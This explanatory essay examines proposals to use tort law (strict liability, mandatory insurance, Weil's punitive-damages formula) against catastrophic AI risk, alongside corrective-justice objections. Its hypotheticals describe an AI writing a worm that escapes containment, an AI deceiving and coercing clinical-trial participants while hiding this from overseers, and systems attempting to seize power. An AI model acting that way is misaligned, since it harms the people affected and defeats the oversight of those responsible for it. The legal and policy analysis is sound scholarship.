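# Corrective-Justice and Civil-Recourse Objections to Using Tort Law to Deter AI Catastrophe

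## Tort lawsuits, catastrophic AI risk and the question in dispute

Tort law lets a person who has suffered a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, sue whoever is responsible for it. It covers car accidents, medical malpractice, defamation, battery and injuries from defective products. In the United States, Britain and other countries whose law descends from England's, judges built most of it case by case, and legislatures have since amended or displaced parts of it. Some legal scholars now want to put it to a new use, giving the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems a financial reason to avoid catastrophes so large that no one could pay for the damage. This plan is hard to reconcile with the view of many philosophers of tort law, who think a tort suit exists to settle what one particular person owes another for having wronged her and regard any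 gain in public safety as a by-product.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

Suppose a driver reading a text message drifts into a cycle lane, hits a cyclist and breaks her leg. The state may prosecute him for a traffic offence, but the cyclist decides whether to bring a tort suit. If she sues, she is the plaintiff and the driver is the defendant, and if she wins, he pays her rather than the public treasury. Had she died, her estate or surviving relatives could have sued in her place. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*, she needs to show only that each part of her claim is more probable than not, a much lower standard than the proof beyond a reasonable doubt required for a criminal conviction. In the United States, a civil jury decides the disputed facts and a judge decides the law; elsewhere in the common-law world, a judge usually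 decides both. Most claims settle before a judge or jury decides them.

Her claim would be for negligence, which has four elements: duty, breach, causation and injury. The driver owed her a duty because everyone on the road must take reasonable care not to hurt other people on it. He breached that duty if he took less care than a reasonable person would have. Doing his best is no defence. In the leading case, a farmer who was warned that his hayrick might catch fire tried to reduce the danger but made it worse, and he had to pay for the neighbour's cottages that burned. Causation means that the injury would not have happened but for the breach. If a pothole had thrown the cyclist sideways into the car, so that even an attentive driver in his own lane would have hit her, the driver's texting would not have caused her injury. Injury means that she must have been harmed. A driver who swerves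 through the cycle lane and misses everyone has been just as careless, but no one can sue him for negligence. Criminal law punishes some attempts, but negligence law has no equivalent, which matters a good deal when the conduct at issue is running a risk that has not yet come to pass.

The same elements apply to an AI developer. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which researchers testing a new model prompt it to write a sophisticated computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. The owner of one of those machines would have to show that the developer owed her reasonable care, that its containment measures fell below that standard, and that better ones would have prevented her loss. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* points out that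 negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. The first suits concern harms on the scale that tort law usually handles. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, alleges that an OpenAI chatbot encouraged him to do it and that the company had rushed the product to market over the objections of some of its safety researchers.

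Strict liability removes one element from the plaintiff's burden. Suppose the cyclist breaks her leg because a stone flies out of a site where a contractor is blasting rock. She must still prove that the blasting caused her injury, but she need not prove that the contractor was careless, and he cannot escape liability by proving that he was careful. An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* (2003), explains the difference in terms of duties. The driver has a duty not to injure others by driving negligently, while the blaster has a duty not to injure them by blasting, however carefully he does it. Courts reserve strict liability for a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area or keeping wild animals, and they seldom add to it.

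If the cyclist wins, the usual remedy is compensatory damages, money meant to make good her loss. If her hospital bills and lost wages come to $60,000 and the jury values her pain at $40,000, the driver owes her $100,000. In theory, she should be indifferent between having both the broken leg and the money and having neither, as the law professor Gabriel Weil explained in a podcast episode, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). Punitive damages are added to compensatory damages and are not based on her loss. American courts generally allow them only for malicious or reckless conduct; Ramakrishnan quotes the phrase "reckless indifference to the rights of others" from the Restatement of Torts, an influential digest of American case law. Racing a friend past a school at twice the speed limit might qualify, but a moment's inattention normally would not. The US Constitution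 also limits how far punitive damages may exceed compensatory ones, and courts outside the United States very rarely award punitive damages.

### When the threat of damages runs out

The prospect of paying damages gives people a reason to take care before anyone gets hurt. A rational contractor who expects to owe $100 for an injury that $90 of precautions would prevent will buy the precautions. That reasoning fails for an uncompensable catastrophe, a harm so large that no one could ever pay or collect the damages. In the AXRP interview, Weil distinguished three ways this can happen. A developer's system might kill a million people, in which case the award would exhaust the company's assets and any plausible insurance policy. He put the ceiling on existing policies at around $10 billion, which covers roughly a thousand deaths at the figure US regulators use for a human life. The system might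 also cause so much disruption that no functioning court remained to hear the claim, or it might cause human extinction, leaving neither plaintiffs nor heirs. The incentive to take care stops growing well before harm reaches that scale, once damages exceed the developer's assets. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in one way, with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way, with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. The expected harm rises from $10 billion to $50 billion, but under strict liability the developer stands to lose everything it owns in both cases, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. A negligence rule does somewhat better, he argues, because extra care might persuade a jury that the developer was not at fault, but this works only if a jury can still hear the case.

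The share of the total danger that damages cannot cover depends on how likely one thinks the worst outcomes are. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, holds that damages cannot cover most of the expected harm from AI. He would add punitive damages to suits over smaller, payable harms to reflect the catastrophe that the developer had risked. Other proposals, such as Tsalidis's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), stay closer to familiar categories. Tsalidis asks for strict liability when the most powerful systems cause harm on a scale that no victim or insurer could absorb. Taken alone, that rule would spare victims from proving fault, but it would leave the developer in Ramakrishnan's example with the same flat incentive, since strict liability does not increase the amount a bankrupt company can pay.

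### Two accounts of what tort law is for

Whether any of this is a proper use of tort law depends partly on what one thinks tort law is for. Some theorists think it is for deterrence. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes observed in 1881 that lawsuits are a wasteful way to compensate injured people, because deciding who was at fault is expensive and someone whose injurer was blameless or penniless gets nothing. He concluded that tort liability must instead serve to hold people responsible for the damage they cause and to discourage dangerous conduct. Economists of law later made the second idea precise. On the dominant version, tort law aims to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. The $100,000 therefore matters because of what other drivers learn from it. Richard Posner, a founder of this school, even argued that the cyclist receives the money only so that she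 has a reason to sue and, as a private attorney general, enforce a safety policy on everyone's behalf. Someone who sees tort law this way will regard uncompensable catastrophe as an extreme case of an ordinary problem, and a change in the damages rules as a way to fix it.

Theorists in the other family start from the cyclist's complaint in court, which is that this driver hurt her, not that the roads carry too much risk. Believers in corrective justice hold that the driver owes her repair of the injury because he wrongfully inflicted it. Believers in civil recourse hold that the state owes her the power to sue him, which she may use or not. The two camps disagree about remedies but agree that a tort is a relational wrong, the breach of a duty owed to a particular person. Both accept that lawsuits deter, but they deny that deterrence explains why this plaintiff recovers from this defendant,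 since a fine paid to the government would do as much for road safety. Someone who holds this view has an obvious reason to object to making a developer pay, in a suit by one injured person, for a disaster that never happened.

The dispute is therefore about whether using tort liability to prevent an uncompensable catastrophe distorts tort law and, if it does, whether that is a reason to prefer ex ante regulation. Ex ante regulation means rules, licences or inspections that bind a developer before any harm occurs.

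Few tort theorists have addressed either question in relation to catastrophic AI risk, and their general writings leave much of both unsettled. Scholars who do write about AI have mostly argued about which instrument works better. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that tort law should play a subsidiary role, partly because it cannot make a company take proper care against harms larger than the company is worth. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability directly addresses the underlying problem, which is that developers impose risks on people outside any transaction with them. Whether an objection from justice is sound does not depend on how well Weil's damages would deter.

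### Interpretive, normative and institutional objections

"Tort law is not for deterrence" can mean three things, and shifting between them causes a good deal of confusion. It may be an interpretive claim that deterrence is not the purpose of existing tort law. It may be a normative claim that nobody should use tort law to deter, whatever its purpose has been so far. Or it may be shorthand for an institutional claim that courts lack the authority or skill to use it that way.

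The interpretive claim is about existing law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Tort Law* says the same about the opposite thesis, since people who say that the goal of tort law is deterrence are not talking about "some logically possible tort law". The evidence on either side is therefore doctrinal, including the rule that the plaintiff must be the person wronged, the rule that careless conduct that injures no one gives rise to no negligence claim, and the practice of paying damages to the victim. But a theorist could be right about existing law without having given any reason not to reform it. New Zealand has replaced tort suits for personal injury with a public insurance scheme, and nearly every common-law country has done something similar for workplace accidents. Most scholars concede that legislatures were entitled to do so. If a legislature may abolish a whole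 class of tort suits for policy reasons, a correct description of how those suits used to work is hardly a reason why it may not give them a new purpose.

In practice, describing tort law is hard to separate from defending it. Gardner, in *Tort Law and its Theory*, notes that economists often profess only to explain the law, but that explaining it by the reasons in its favour is already a kind of justification. He also finds it odd, at first sight, that theorists on every side count a good fit with existing law in their theory's favour, since a person might reflect on tort law and decide that it is worthless. He suggests that they write for readers who already think it broadly justified. This seems right, and those who object to using tort law to deter AI catastrophe need a similar premise. To argue that tort law should be left as it is because it is about wrongs between persons, they must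 assume that the existing practice has a value which the new use would damage.

The normative claim supplies that premise, and one can accept the interpretive claim while rejecting the normative one. Ramakrishnan does roughly this. In a footnote he says that ideas of justice between plaintiff and defendant lie at the core of tort doctrine, but that where the risks are gigantic, as with a biological catastrophe, it is plausible that preventing harm and providing benefits "swamp the normative significance of interpersonal justice between litigants". He gives justice more weight when the stakes are lower. For example, he thinks it is arguably wrong to make a plaintiff who was injured by a malfunctioning chatbot and has a good claim bear extra costs of proof merely so that the public learns more about developers' conduct. His position suggests that the normative objection may be strong in everyday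 litigation but weaken as the number of lives at risk grows. However, he does not argue at length for the point about gigantic risks. A committed corrective-justice theorist would ask why large stakes should change what one litigant owes another when the state has other ways to protect everyone else.

A person can also hold the normative claim without the interpretive one, by believing that judges already decide many cases with incentives in mind but should stop doing so.

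Even supporters of deterrence can raise institutional objections, because these do not depend on a theory of justice. One objection concerns judges' authority to change tort law. In *The Role of Tort Theory*, Simons (2024) defends judges' reluctance to remake tort rules radically. Simons argues that because judges have the power to create and expand common-law doctrine, they are right to be cautious about using it too aggressively, given their role relative to the legislature's. A statute would answer this objection, because judges would be applying rules the legislature had made. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, for example, which set up a special regime of liability and compulsory insurance for civilian nuclear power.

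Doubts about whether judges and juries have the skill to decide these cases are harder to resolve by legislation. Van der Merwe and colleagues think it arguable that they lack the expertise to say whether an AI developer took reasonable care, and estimating the probability of a catastrophe that did not occur is harder still. In the AXRP interview, Weil replied that juries need not be accurate, because a developer deciding whether to release a model responds to the damages it expects on average. Errors in individual verdicts therefore do no harm provided that they do not lean systematically one way. The argument depends largely on that condition, and nobody could check whether juries met it, because there is no record of AI catastrophes to compare with their estimates. Insurers, by contrast, can check their estimates of road accidents against millions of past collisions. Regulators would lack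 a record of AI catastrophes too, so the difficulty favours regulation only if an agency would guess better than a jury.

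## Tort damages as a price on catastrophic risk

The economic argument for making AI developers pay begins with externalities, which are costs that an activity imposes on people outside the transaction. When a developer sells an AI system to a business, the price depends on what the system cost to build and what the buyer hopes to gain from it. Neither party has a financial reason to count the risk of injury to strangers, so both can profit from a sale that leaves other people worse off. In the AXRP interview, Gabriel Weil imagined a developer with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. If each of eight billion lives is worth $10 million, the expected loss of life is $80 billion, while the expected profit is $50 billion. A developer worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that in the disaster, so its own expected loss is at most $1 million.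 The developer therefore has a strong financial reason to take the gamble, even though it is bad for the world unless the system has large benefits that its profits don't reflect.

### Making the developer bear the cost

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the law professor Guido Calabresi argued for charging the costs of accidents to the activities that cause them. Dangerous activities would then become more expensive, and people would do less of them or find safer ways to do them. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, later worked out the mathematics. Suppose a company spends x on precautions, the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident would do harm H. The total cost to society is x + p(x)H, the spending on precautions plus the expected harm. A company that has to pay for the harm whenever it happens faces the same total, so the level of precaution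 that minimizes its cost also minimizes society's. To bring this about, a court only has to measure the harm and make the company pay for it, without knowing what precautions were available.

Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of doing $100 million of harm. One round of testing costs $4 million and lowers the chance to 4%; a second costs another $5 million and lowers it to 3%. The total expected cost is $10 million with no testing, $8 million with one round and $12 million with two. A developer that pays for the harm will buy the first round and stop, because the second costs $5 million and prevents only $1 million of expected harm. A developer that never pays for the harm will not test at all. On this theory the right amount of risk is seldom zero, because reducing risk further can cost more than the expected harm it prevents.

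Negligence law gives weaker incentives than strict liability, because a company that took reasonable care pays nothing for the harm it still causes. Shavell pointed out that this affects how much of an activity people undertake. A careful motorist has no legal reason to drive less, even though every extra mile endangers others. Courts could in principle ask whether a trip was worth making, but they rarely do. As Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024) observes, a court hearing a road accident case asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle. With advanced AI, the choices that courts don't examine may matter most. Nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe, so the best precaution may be to delay release, and only strict liability makes the developer pay for the consequences of going ahead.

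A tax could also put a price on risk, and Weil, a former advocate of carbon taxes, prefers one for climate change. Every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage and is easy to count, but no flood victim can trace her loss to a particular tonne. He told AXRP that it is harder to know what to tax in AI, because two models of the same size may differ greatly in danger, depending on how carefully their developers worked. But a victim can usually identify the AI system that injured her. Liability would in effect tax misalignment, the tendency of a system to pursue goals its makers did not intend, and the developer of a well-made system would pay much less than the developer of a poorly made one.

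### Dividing the harm by the chance of liability

All this assumes that injurers pay for the harm they cause, but often they do not. The victim may never learn who injured her, or a lawsuit may cost more than it could recover. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) concluded in *Punitive Damages* that deterrence ordinarily calls for punitive damages if and only if the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability.

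If a court holds an injurer liable for harm H with probability q, and he then pays damages D, his expected payment for each injury is qD. He has the right incentive if this equals the harm, so D should be H/q. When q is 1, compensatory damages are enough. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, gives the example of a one-in-four chance of punishment, for which the penalty is four times the harm. If a company does $100,000 of harm to each of four people and only one sues, she recovers $400,000 under this formula, of which $300,000 is punitive. The company then pays what it would have paid if all four had sued and won.

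The calculation does not depend on how badly the injurer behaved, so economists have long objected to the American rule that reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. Calandrillo (2012) argues that courts should award them even without egregious behaviour when a defendant has previously escaped liability, whether by design or by luck. He also argues that enormous awards for merely offensive conduct can deter too much. However, Craswell compared different ways of setting penalties and found that the best penalty often differs from the one the multiplier gives, which is harm divided by probability. In one regime the best penalty is never higher than that figure, and in another it can be higher or lower.

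For human extinction, q is zero, so H/q is undefined and no court could award it. A court has to award damages for that risk in some other case.

### Collecting before the catastrophe

Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risk when something smaller goes wrong. His standard example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them and hides this from its human overseers. Some participants become seriously ill and sue. This is a near-miss case because the developer presumably thought the system was trustworthy and could not have been confident that its dishonesty would come out in a drug trial instead of somewhere far worse. In the version Weil published with figures, 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, and the jury finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of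 a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000, so the developer would pay $10 million in compensation and $2 billion in punitive damages.

The participants must first establish liability, and a negligence claim may fail because no reasonable precaution would have prevented the deception. Weil therefore wants courts or legislatures to treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. Many tort scholars support strict liability for similar reasons. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) summarises their argument that businesses distributing AI commercially should be strictly liable because AI decisions are so opaque that victims will ordinarily be unable to prove fault or a defect. Geistfeld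 thinks this reasoning is biased because it leaves out the cost of insurance.

The last part of Weil's plan is mandatory liability insurance. The threat of damages affects only people who believe they may have to pay, and some AI executives think talk of catastrophe is nonsense. Weil would therefore require developers to buy more coverage as their systems' dangerous capabilities increase. A developer that could not find an affordable policy, or persuade investors to put up enough capital to do without one, could not release its system. The decision to release would then rest partly with an insurer, which loses money if it underestimates the risk. The requirement depends on the liability rules, since developers need liability insurance only if they can be sued. In comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, Weil and Arnold (2025) criticised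 it for suggesting that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs they cause.

The line between insurable and uninsurable harm also determines which risks compensatory damages cover and which are left to punitive damages. Weil's paper put the line at $1 trillion, a hundred times the current ceiling of about $10 billion. He would start low and let developers prove that they can buy more coverage. If a developer obtained a $100 billion policy, compensatory damages would cover the risk of harms up to that amount, and only the risk of larger harms would enter the punitive award. One legal obstacle is that some states, including California and New York, forbid insurers to pay punitive damages, on the ground that wrongdoers should bear the punishment themselves. Unless legislatures changed this, insurers there would have no financial stake in the damages meant to reflect catastrophic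 risk.

### The formula

Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for the punitive damages, S, due to a single plaintiff:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the total expected harm from the developer's conduct for which no one could collect damages. In the clinical trial it was $2 billion. CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the same conduct, so CP/CT is her share of the compensatory damages. A trial participant's share is $100,000 divided by $10 million, or one hundredth, and one hundredth of $2 billion is $20 million. Without the formula's last fraction, it is Polinsky and Shavell's rule in another form, because her whole award, CP + S, then equals CP divided by CT/(CT + N), and CT/(CT + N) is the proportion of the expected harm for which a court can make the developer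 pay.

The last fraction adjusts for how closely her injury is connected with the catastrophic risk. EP is the elasticity of that risk with respect to her injury. If precautions that halved the expected injury would also have halved the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they would have cut that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms. Suppose the system running the trial also had an ordinary software bug that cost the hospital's suppliers $10 million. Participants and suppliers have lost the same amount, but EP is 1 for the participants and, say, 0.2 for the suppliers, so the average is 0.6. The participants as a group would then receive about $1.67 billion in punitive damages, and the suppliers about $333 million. This gives the developer five times as much reason to prevent the deception as to fix the bug, because preventing the deception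 reduces the risk of catastrophe five times as much.

Because the plaintiffs' shares always add up to the whole of N, a developer that prevents most of the small injuries but leaves the catastrophic risk untouched will pay less in compensatory damages but, on average, just as much in punitive damages. In the AXRP interview, Weil described a company whose pre-release tests show that a model may be dangerous. The company can cheaply train away the specific behaviour the testers noticed, but this would almost certainly leave the underlying problem in place. It can also retrain an earlier version, which costs more, or wait for better safety techniques, which costs the most. The formula offers little reward for the cheap option because it reduces CT but not N.

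N is the harm that a reasonable person would have expected when the developer trained or released the system, given what the developer knew or should have known. Weil suggests estimating it by adding up the expected harm from separate routes to catastrophe. For each route, some tests would estimate the probability that the system could follow it, and others the probability that it would if it could. The total is a lower bound, because testers will not think of every route. The near miss may suggest routes to examine, but testers should not raise the probability of any route because the near miss happened, since the developer did not know that it would.

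The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a more mechanical rule to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Punitive damages would rise by a set formula with each danger sign from a checklist that applied to the case. Weil thought the checklist arbitrary, because many of its items are matters of degree and he saw no reason to weight them equally. He preferred a rough estimate of the quantity that matters.

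### What one plaintiff would receive

Weil's odds from the interview show how large the awards could become. He supposed that releasing a new system carried a 0.01% risk of a disaster with a million deaths and a one-in-a-million risk of human extinction. The first risk amounts to 100 expected deaths and the second, with a population of eight billion, to 8,000. At $10 million a life, these 8,100 expected deaths make N equal to $81 billion. Almost 99% of this comes from the extinction risk, so the total depends heavily on a probability that nobody can observe. If the jury put extinction at one in ten million instead, N would fall to $9 billion.

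Suppose that the system injures one person, causing a $10 million loss, and that the injury was bound to happen before any catastrophe. She is the only plaintiff, so CP/CT is 1, and the elasticities cancel out. She would receive $10 million in compensatory damages and $81 billion in punitive damages.

A near miss may not come first, however. If it had only a 10% chance of happening, the expected compensable harm, CT, was $1 million, and the formula gives her $810 billion. The award has to be ten times as large because the developer faces it only one time in ten. Weil's post is inconsistent on this point. It defines CT as expected harm but later suggests estimating it from the harm that the system has actually done, which is $10 million however unlikely the accident was. The difference is large:

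| Chance of a near miss | Punitive award if CT is expected harm | Developer's expected payment | Punitive award if CT is actual harm | Developer's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $81 billion | $81 billion | $81 billion | $81 billion |
| 10% | $810 billion | $81 billion | $81 billion | $8.1 billion |
| 1% | $8.1 trillion | $81 billion | $81 billion | $810 million |

Only the first method makes the developer bear the full risk, but it soon produces awards that no one could pay, so the original problem returns in the near-miss case. Weil accepts this limit. He calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages can address harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum, but with ten near misses they can address only ten times that sum. If policies are capped at $10 billion, the limit is a million deaths in the first case and 10,000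 in the second. Covering extinction, valued at $80 quadrillion, would require eight million near misses per extinction under that cap, or 80,000 if the largest collectable award were $1 trillion.

Even an award the developer could not pay in full might change its behaviour a good deal. Suppose a company worth $500 billion releases the system in Weil's example. If it loses everything only in a catastrophe, its expected loss is about $50 million. If it also loses everything in a near miss, which has a 10% chance, its expected loss is about $50 billion, roughly a thousand times as much. A board that could ignore the first figure would find it hard to ignore the second. This deterrent effect is the best reason to take the proposal seriously, and it does not require juries to get N exactly right.

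Yet the threat of bankruptcy does not encourage the right precautions. An award of either $810 billion or $540 billion would ruin the company, so it gains nothing by cutting the catastrophic risk by a third. It does gain $25 billion by halving the chance of the near miss. If the company could pay the award, the formula would cancel that gain by doubling the damages, but doubling a debt it already cannot pay has no effect. Weil told AXRP that he worries about developers fixing small failures without solving the underlying problem, but his formula guards against this only while the developer can pay.

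The proposal also depends on dangerous systems failing visibly before they fail catastrophically. Interviewer Daniel Filan suggested that a very capable system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil replied that some systems will try to seize power and fail, and that others will have aims so narrow or short-term that they do not mind being caught. He added that developers need only expect such cases, which may never occur if the threat of damages works well enough. But if developers can be confident that a certain kind of catastrophe will come without warning, the threat gives them no reason to prevent it, and Weil concedes that it would then take other policies to do so.

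### What the law would have to change

Weil regards strict liability as a fairly modest request because courts would only have to add one item to the list of abnormally dangerous activities. He still expects them to resist unless someone persuades them that AI is as risky as he believes. His proposal also requires courts to be flexible about foreseeability. If a driver cuts off a motorist and delays her by 30 seconds, and another car hits her two miles down the road, the first driver is not liable, because no one could have foreseen that collision. AI developers openly predict that misaligned systems could do harm, but they can rarely predict how. Plaintiffs would lose many cases unless courts asked only whether the general type of harm was foreseeable.

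When someone is wrongfully killed, her estate can claim for what she suffered before death, such as pain and hospital bills, and her relatives can claim for what they lost. In almost every state, no one can claim for what her life was worth to her. Taken literally, these rules put the damages for a quick and painless human extinction at zero, since there would be no suffering beforehand and no relatives afterwards. Weil doubts that a court persuaded by the rest of his argument would apply the rules that literally, but he would like legislatures to add the value of life to wrongful-death damages. The worked example's figure of $10 million per life depends on a change of this kind.

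By far the largest change concerns punitive damages. State courts would have to drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, and the US Supreme Court would have to accept the result as constitutional. Weil maintains that state courts clearly have the common-law power to drop the requirement, because judges developed the doctrine and can revise it. He also argues that the change would serve what he takes to be the main purpose of punitive damages, which is to make up for compensatory damages that deter too little. Courts have sometimes changed tort law in plaintiffs' favour, for instance by dividing liability among manufacturers according to market share. Weil's argument is weaker where a statute imposes the requirement. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, the Civil Code requires "oppression, fraud, or malice", and judges cannot repeal a statute.

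Weil does not expect courts to follow his advice. In the interview, he pointed out that they did not follow Polinsky and Shavell, who are more eminent than he is. He would still like litigants to make the argument, partly because even one state's agreement would be valuable and partly because a refusal might prompt legislation. He lists other parts of the plan that need a statute anyway: compulsory insurance, a fund for AI safety that would take part of the punitive damages, and a clear announcement of the rules before the first case arises. Legislatures seldom make it easier to sue, and most tort reform statutes make it harder. He hopes that if politicians ever seriously consider banning or pausing the most powerful systems, making developers pay for the harm they cause will look moderate by comparison.

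The main elements have not changed since. Harvard Law School's notice for his February 2026 talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), lists strict liability, insurance scaled to dangerous capabilities and punitive damages for uninsurable risks. Ramakrishnan cites the underlying article as forthcoming in the Oregon Law Review in 2027 under a new title, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*.

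In the 2024 interview, Weil came close to the justice theorists' objection but did not answer it. He said that in suits between private parties he cares mainly about deterrence and regards compensation as "a happy byproduct", the reverse of the justice theorists' priorities. He acknowledged that law and economics is not the dominant view of tort law, and that punitive damages may also serve to express society's disapproval. On that view, it makes sense to require malice or recklessness, and he recognised that punishing a developer beyond the harm it did, when it may not even have been careless, "doesn't sit right with some people". He replied that the requirement makes little sense for deterrence, but this will not persuade anyone who doubts that tort law should be judged by deterrence. When Filan asked whether someone could defend the reforms on grounds other than efficiency, Weil said that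 it might be possible but that he did not know what such a defence would look like.

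## Corrective justice and the bond between wrongdoer and victim

Philosophers who put justice ahead of deterrence in tort law usually trace the idea to a passage in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. The passage represents two people as lines of equal length, because they count as equals in the dispute between them. When one wrongs the other, he in effect cuts a piece off her line and adds it to his own. If each line was ten centimetres long and he took three, he now has thirteen and she has seven. The judge returns the three centimetres to her, which removes his gain and her loss in one operation. Aristotle called this corrective justice. He distinguished it from distributive justice, which divides a benefit or burden among any number of people according to some standard, such as need. Corrective justice concerns only the two parties, regardless of which is richer or leads the better life.

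In *The Gains and Losses of Corrective Justice* (1994), the Toronto law professor Ernest Weinrib argues that the gains and losses that matter are departures from what each party ought to have under the rule that governs their dealings. Someone who walks across a lawn without damaging it leaves the owner no poorer, yet a court may award her a token sum because he had no right to be there. A homeowner whose driveway a contractor paves by mistake, without her knowledge, is better off but owes nothing. On this account, the picture also covers road accidents, though it seems to fit theft better because the texting driver who broke the cyclist's leg took nothing from her that he could give back. He has more than his due, and she has less than hers, because he broke the rule against carelessly injuring people at her expense.

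Weinrib restates Aristotle's idea in Immanuel Kant's terms. The plaintiff has a right, the defendant has a duty not to violate it, and the two are correlative, meaning that neither exists without the other. In *Deterrence and Corrective Justice* (2002), Weinrib argues that when a court orders the driver to pay the cyclist, it makes a single judgment about both of them, so the same reason must justify both her winning and his losing. His carelessly breaking her leg is such a reason. The fact that he can easily pay concerns only him, her need for the money concerns only her, and the lesson other drivers might learn from the verdict has nothing in particular to do with either of them. Weinrib excludes all three because he thinks it unfair to settle the terms between two people by considerations that do not apply to both.

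The American philosopher Jules Coleman treats corrective justice as a duty to repair the losses one has wrongfully caused. His early version aimed only to annul wrongful gains and losses, and a public fund could do that for an injured cyclist as well as the driver who hit him could. Coleman later abandoned this version and held that the person responsible for a wrong must undo its effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compares his principle to retribution. Someone can believe that serious criminals deserve punishment without having a list of serious crimes, and Coleman similarly leaves another theory to determine which losses are wrongful.

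Arthur Ripstein doubts that anyone can separate the repair from the wrong in this way. Ripstein (2011), in *Civil Recourse and Separation of Wrongs and Remedies*, describes private wrongs as interference with another person's means, chiefly her body and her property. People interfere either by using her means without permission, as a trespasser does, or by damaging them through dangerous use of their own things, as the driver does. He compares "wrong" to "uncle", because a man is either an uncle or not, and is one only in relation to a particular niece or nephew. So nobody wrongs the cyclist merely by endangering her, because she can still use her legs as she pleases until someone hits her. Ripstein also holds that the driver owes her no repair until she demands it and a court agrees, whereas for Coleman the duty arises from the wrongful loss itself.

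These disagreements affect how far each theory allows tort law to be used to prevent disasters. Weinrib wrote that "the purpose of private law is to be private law". Few of his allies go that far, as Oberdiek observes in *Method and Morality in the New Private Law of Torts*, and most regard corrective justice as the goal of tort law. A goal can compete with other goals, so these theorists might let a legislature give up some corrective justice for a large enough gain in safety. Weinrib cannot accept that trade within tort law, because on his view a judge who decides a private suit for the sake of public safety is no longer engaged in a coherent form of private law.

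### The structural argument

All three nevertheless accept an argument against the deterrence view that Weinrib and Coleman developed from the 1980s onwards. Applied to the cyclist, it runs like this:

1. Suppose the reason for making the driver pay is to discourage careless driving.
2. He must then lose money, but it makes no difference to road safety whether the cyclist, a hospital or the treasury receives it.
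3. The sum should be whatever best discourages drivers like him. If only one in four of them ever has to pay, that is about four times the cyclist's loss.
4. A driver who is equally careless but happens to hit no one is just as dangerous, so there is as much reason to charge him.
5. Courts nonetheless award the money to the person whom the driver wronged, normally measure it by her loss, and dismiss any negligence claim against the driver who hit no one. They treat these rules as part of what liability is, and would not drop them if someone found a cheaper deterrent.
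6. If deterrence were the point, these features would be accidents. They are what one would expect if the suit exists to repair a wrong that one person did to another.

Economists can explain some of this. When injurers always pay, an award equal to the harm gives them the right incentive, which explains why courts measure damages by the plaintiff's loss. Courts also have a practical reason to wait for an injury. A driver who runs a one in 1,000 risk of doing $100,000 of harm, and pays in full if he does it, faces an expected cost of $100. Charging every driver who takes that risk $100 would have the same effect, but courts would have to estimate the danger of countless incidents in which nothing happened.

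Both explanations assume that the injurer can pay. When he can't, deterring him requires charging him for the risk before it causes harm, but negligence law gives no one a claim at that stage. The rule that careless conduct creates no liability unless it injures someone is therefore hardest to explain by deterrence in the cases that worry Weil.

### Paying victims to sue

An economic account must also explain why the damages go to the victim. In his textbook on the economics of law, Richard Posner at first dismissed this as, "from an economic standpoint, a detail". He later explained that the victim receives the money so that she has a reason to sue, which is a better answer than the theorists sometimes allow. The cyclist knows that she is hurt, probably saw the car and has the medical records, so she is the kind of person a government should recruit if it wants private citizens to report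 careless drivers.

But the government would have no reason to recruit only people like her. If a passing motorist filmed the crash and the cyclist remembers nothing, the motorist would make the better enforcer, yet he has no claim. The government would also have no reason to pay enforcers exactly what they lost. Weinrib cites a proposal by the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Yeon-Koo Che, under which the defendant would pay more than the victim's loss, the victim would receive less, and the state would keep the difference to cover its costs. He takes such schemes as evidence that, for anyone interested only in incentives, the tie between wrongdoer and victim is a constraint to work around.

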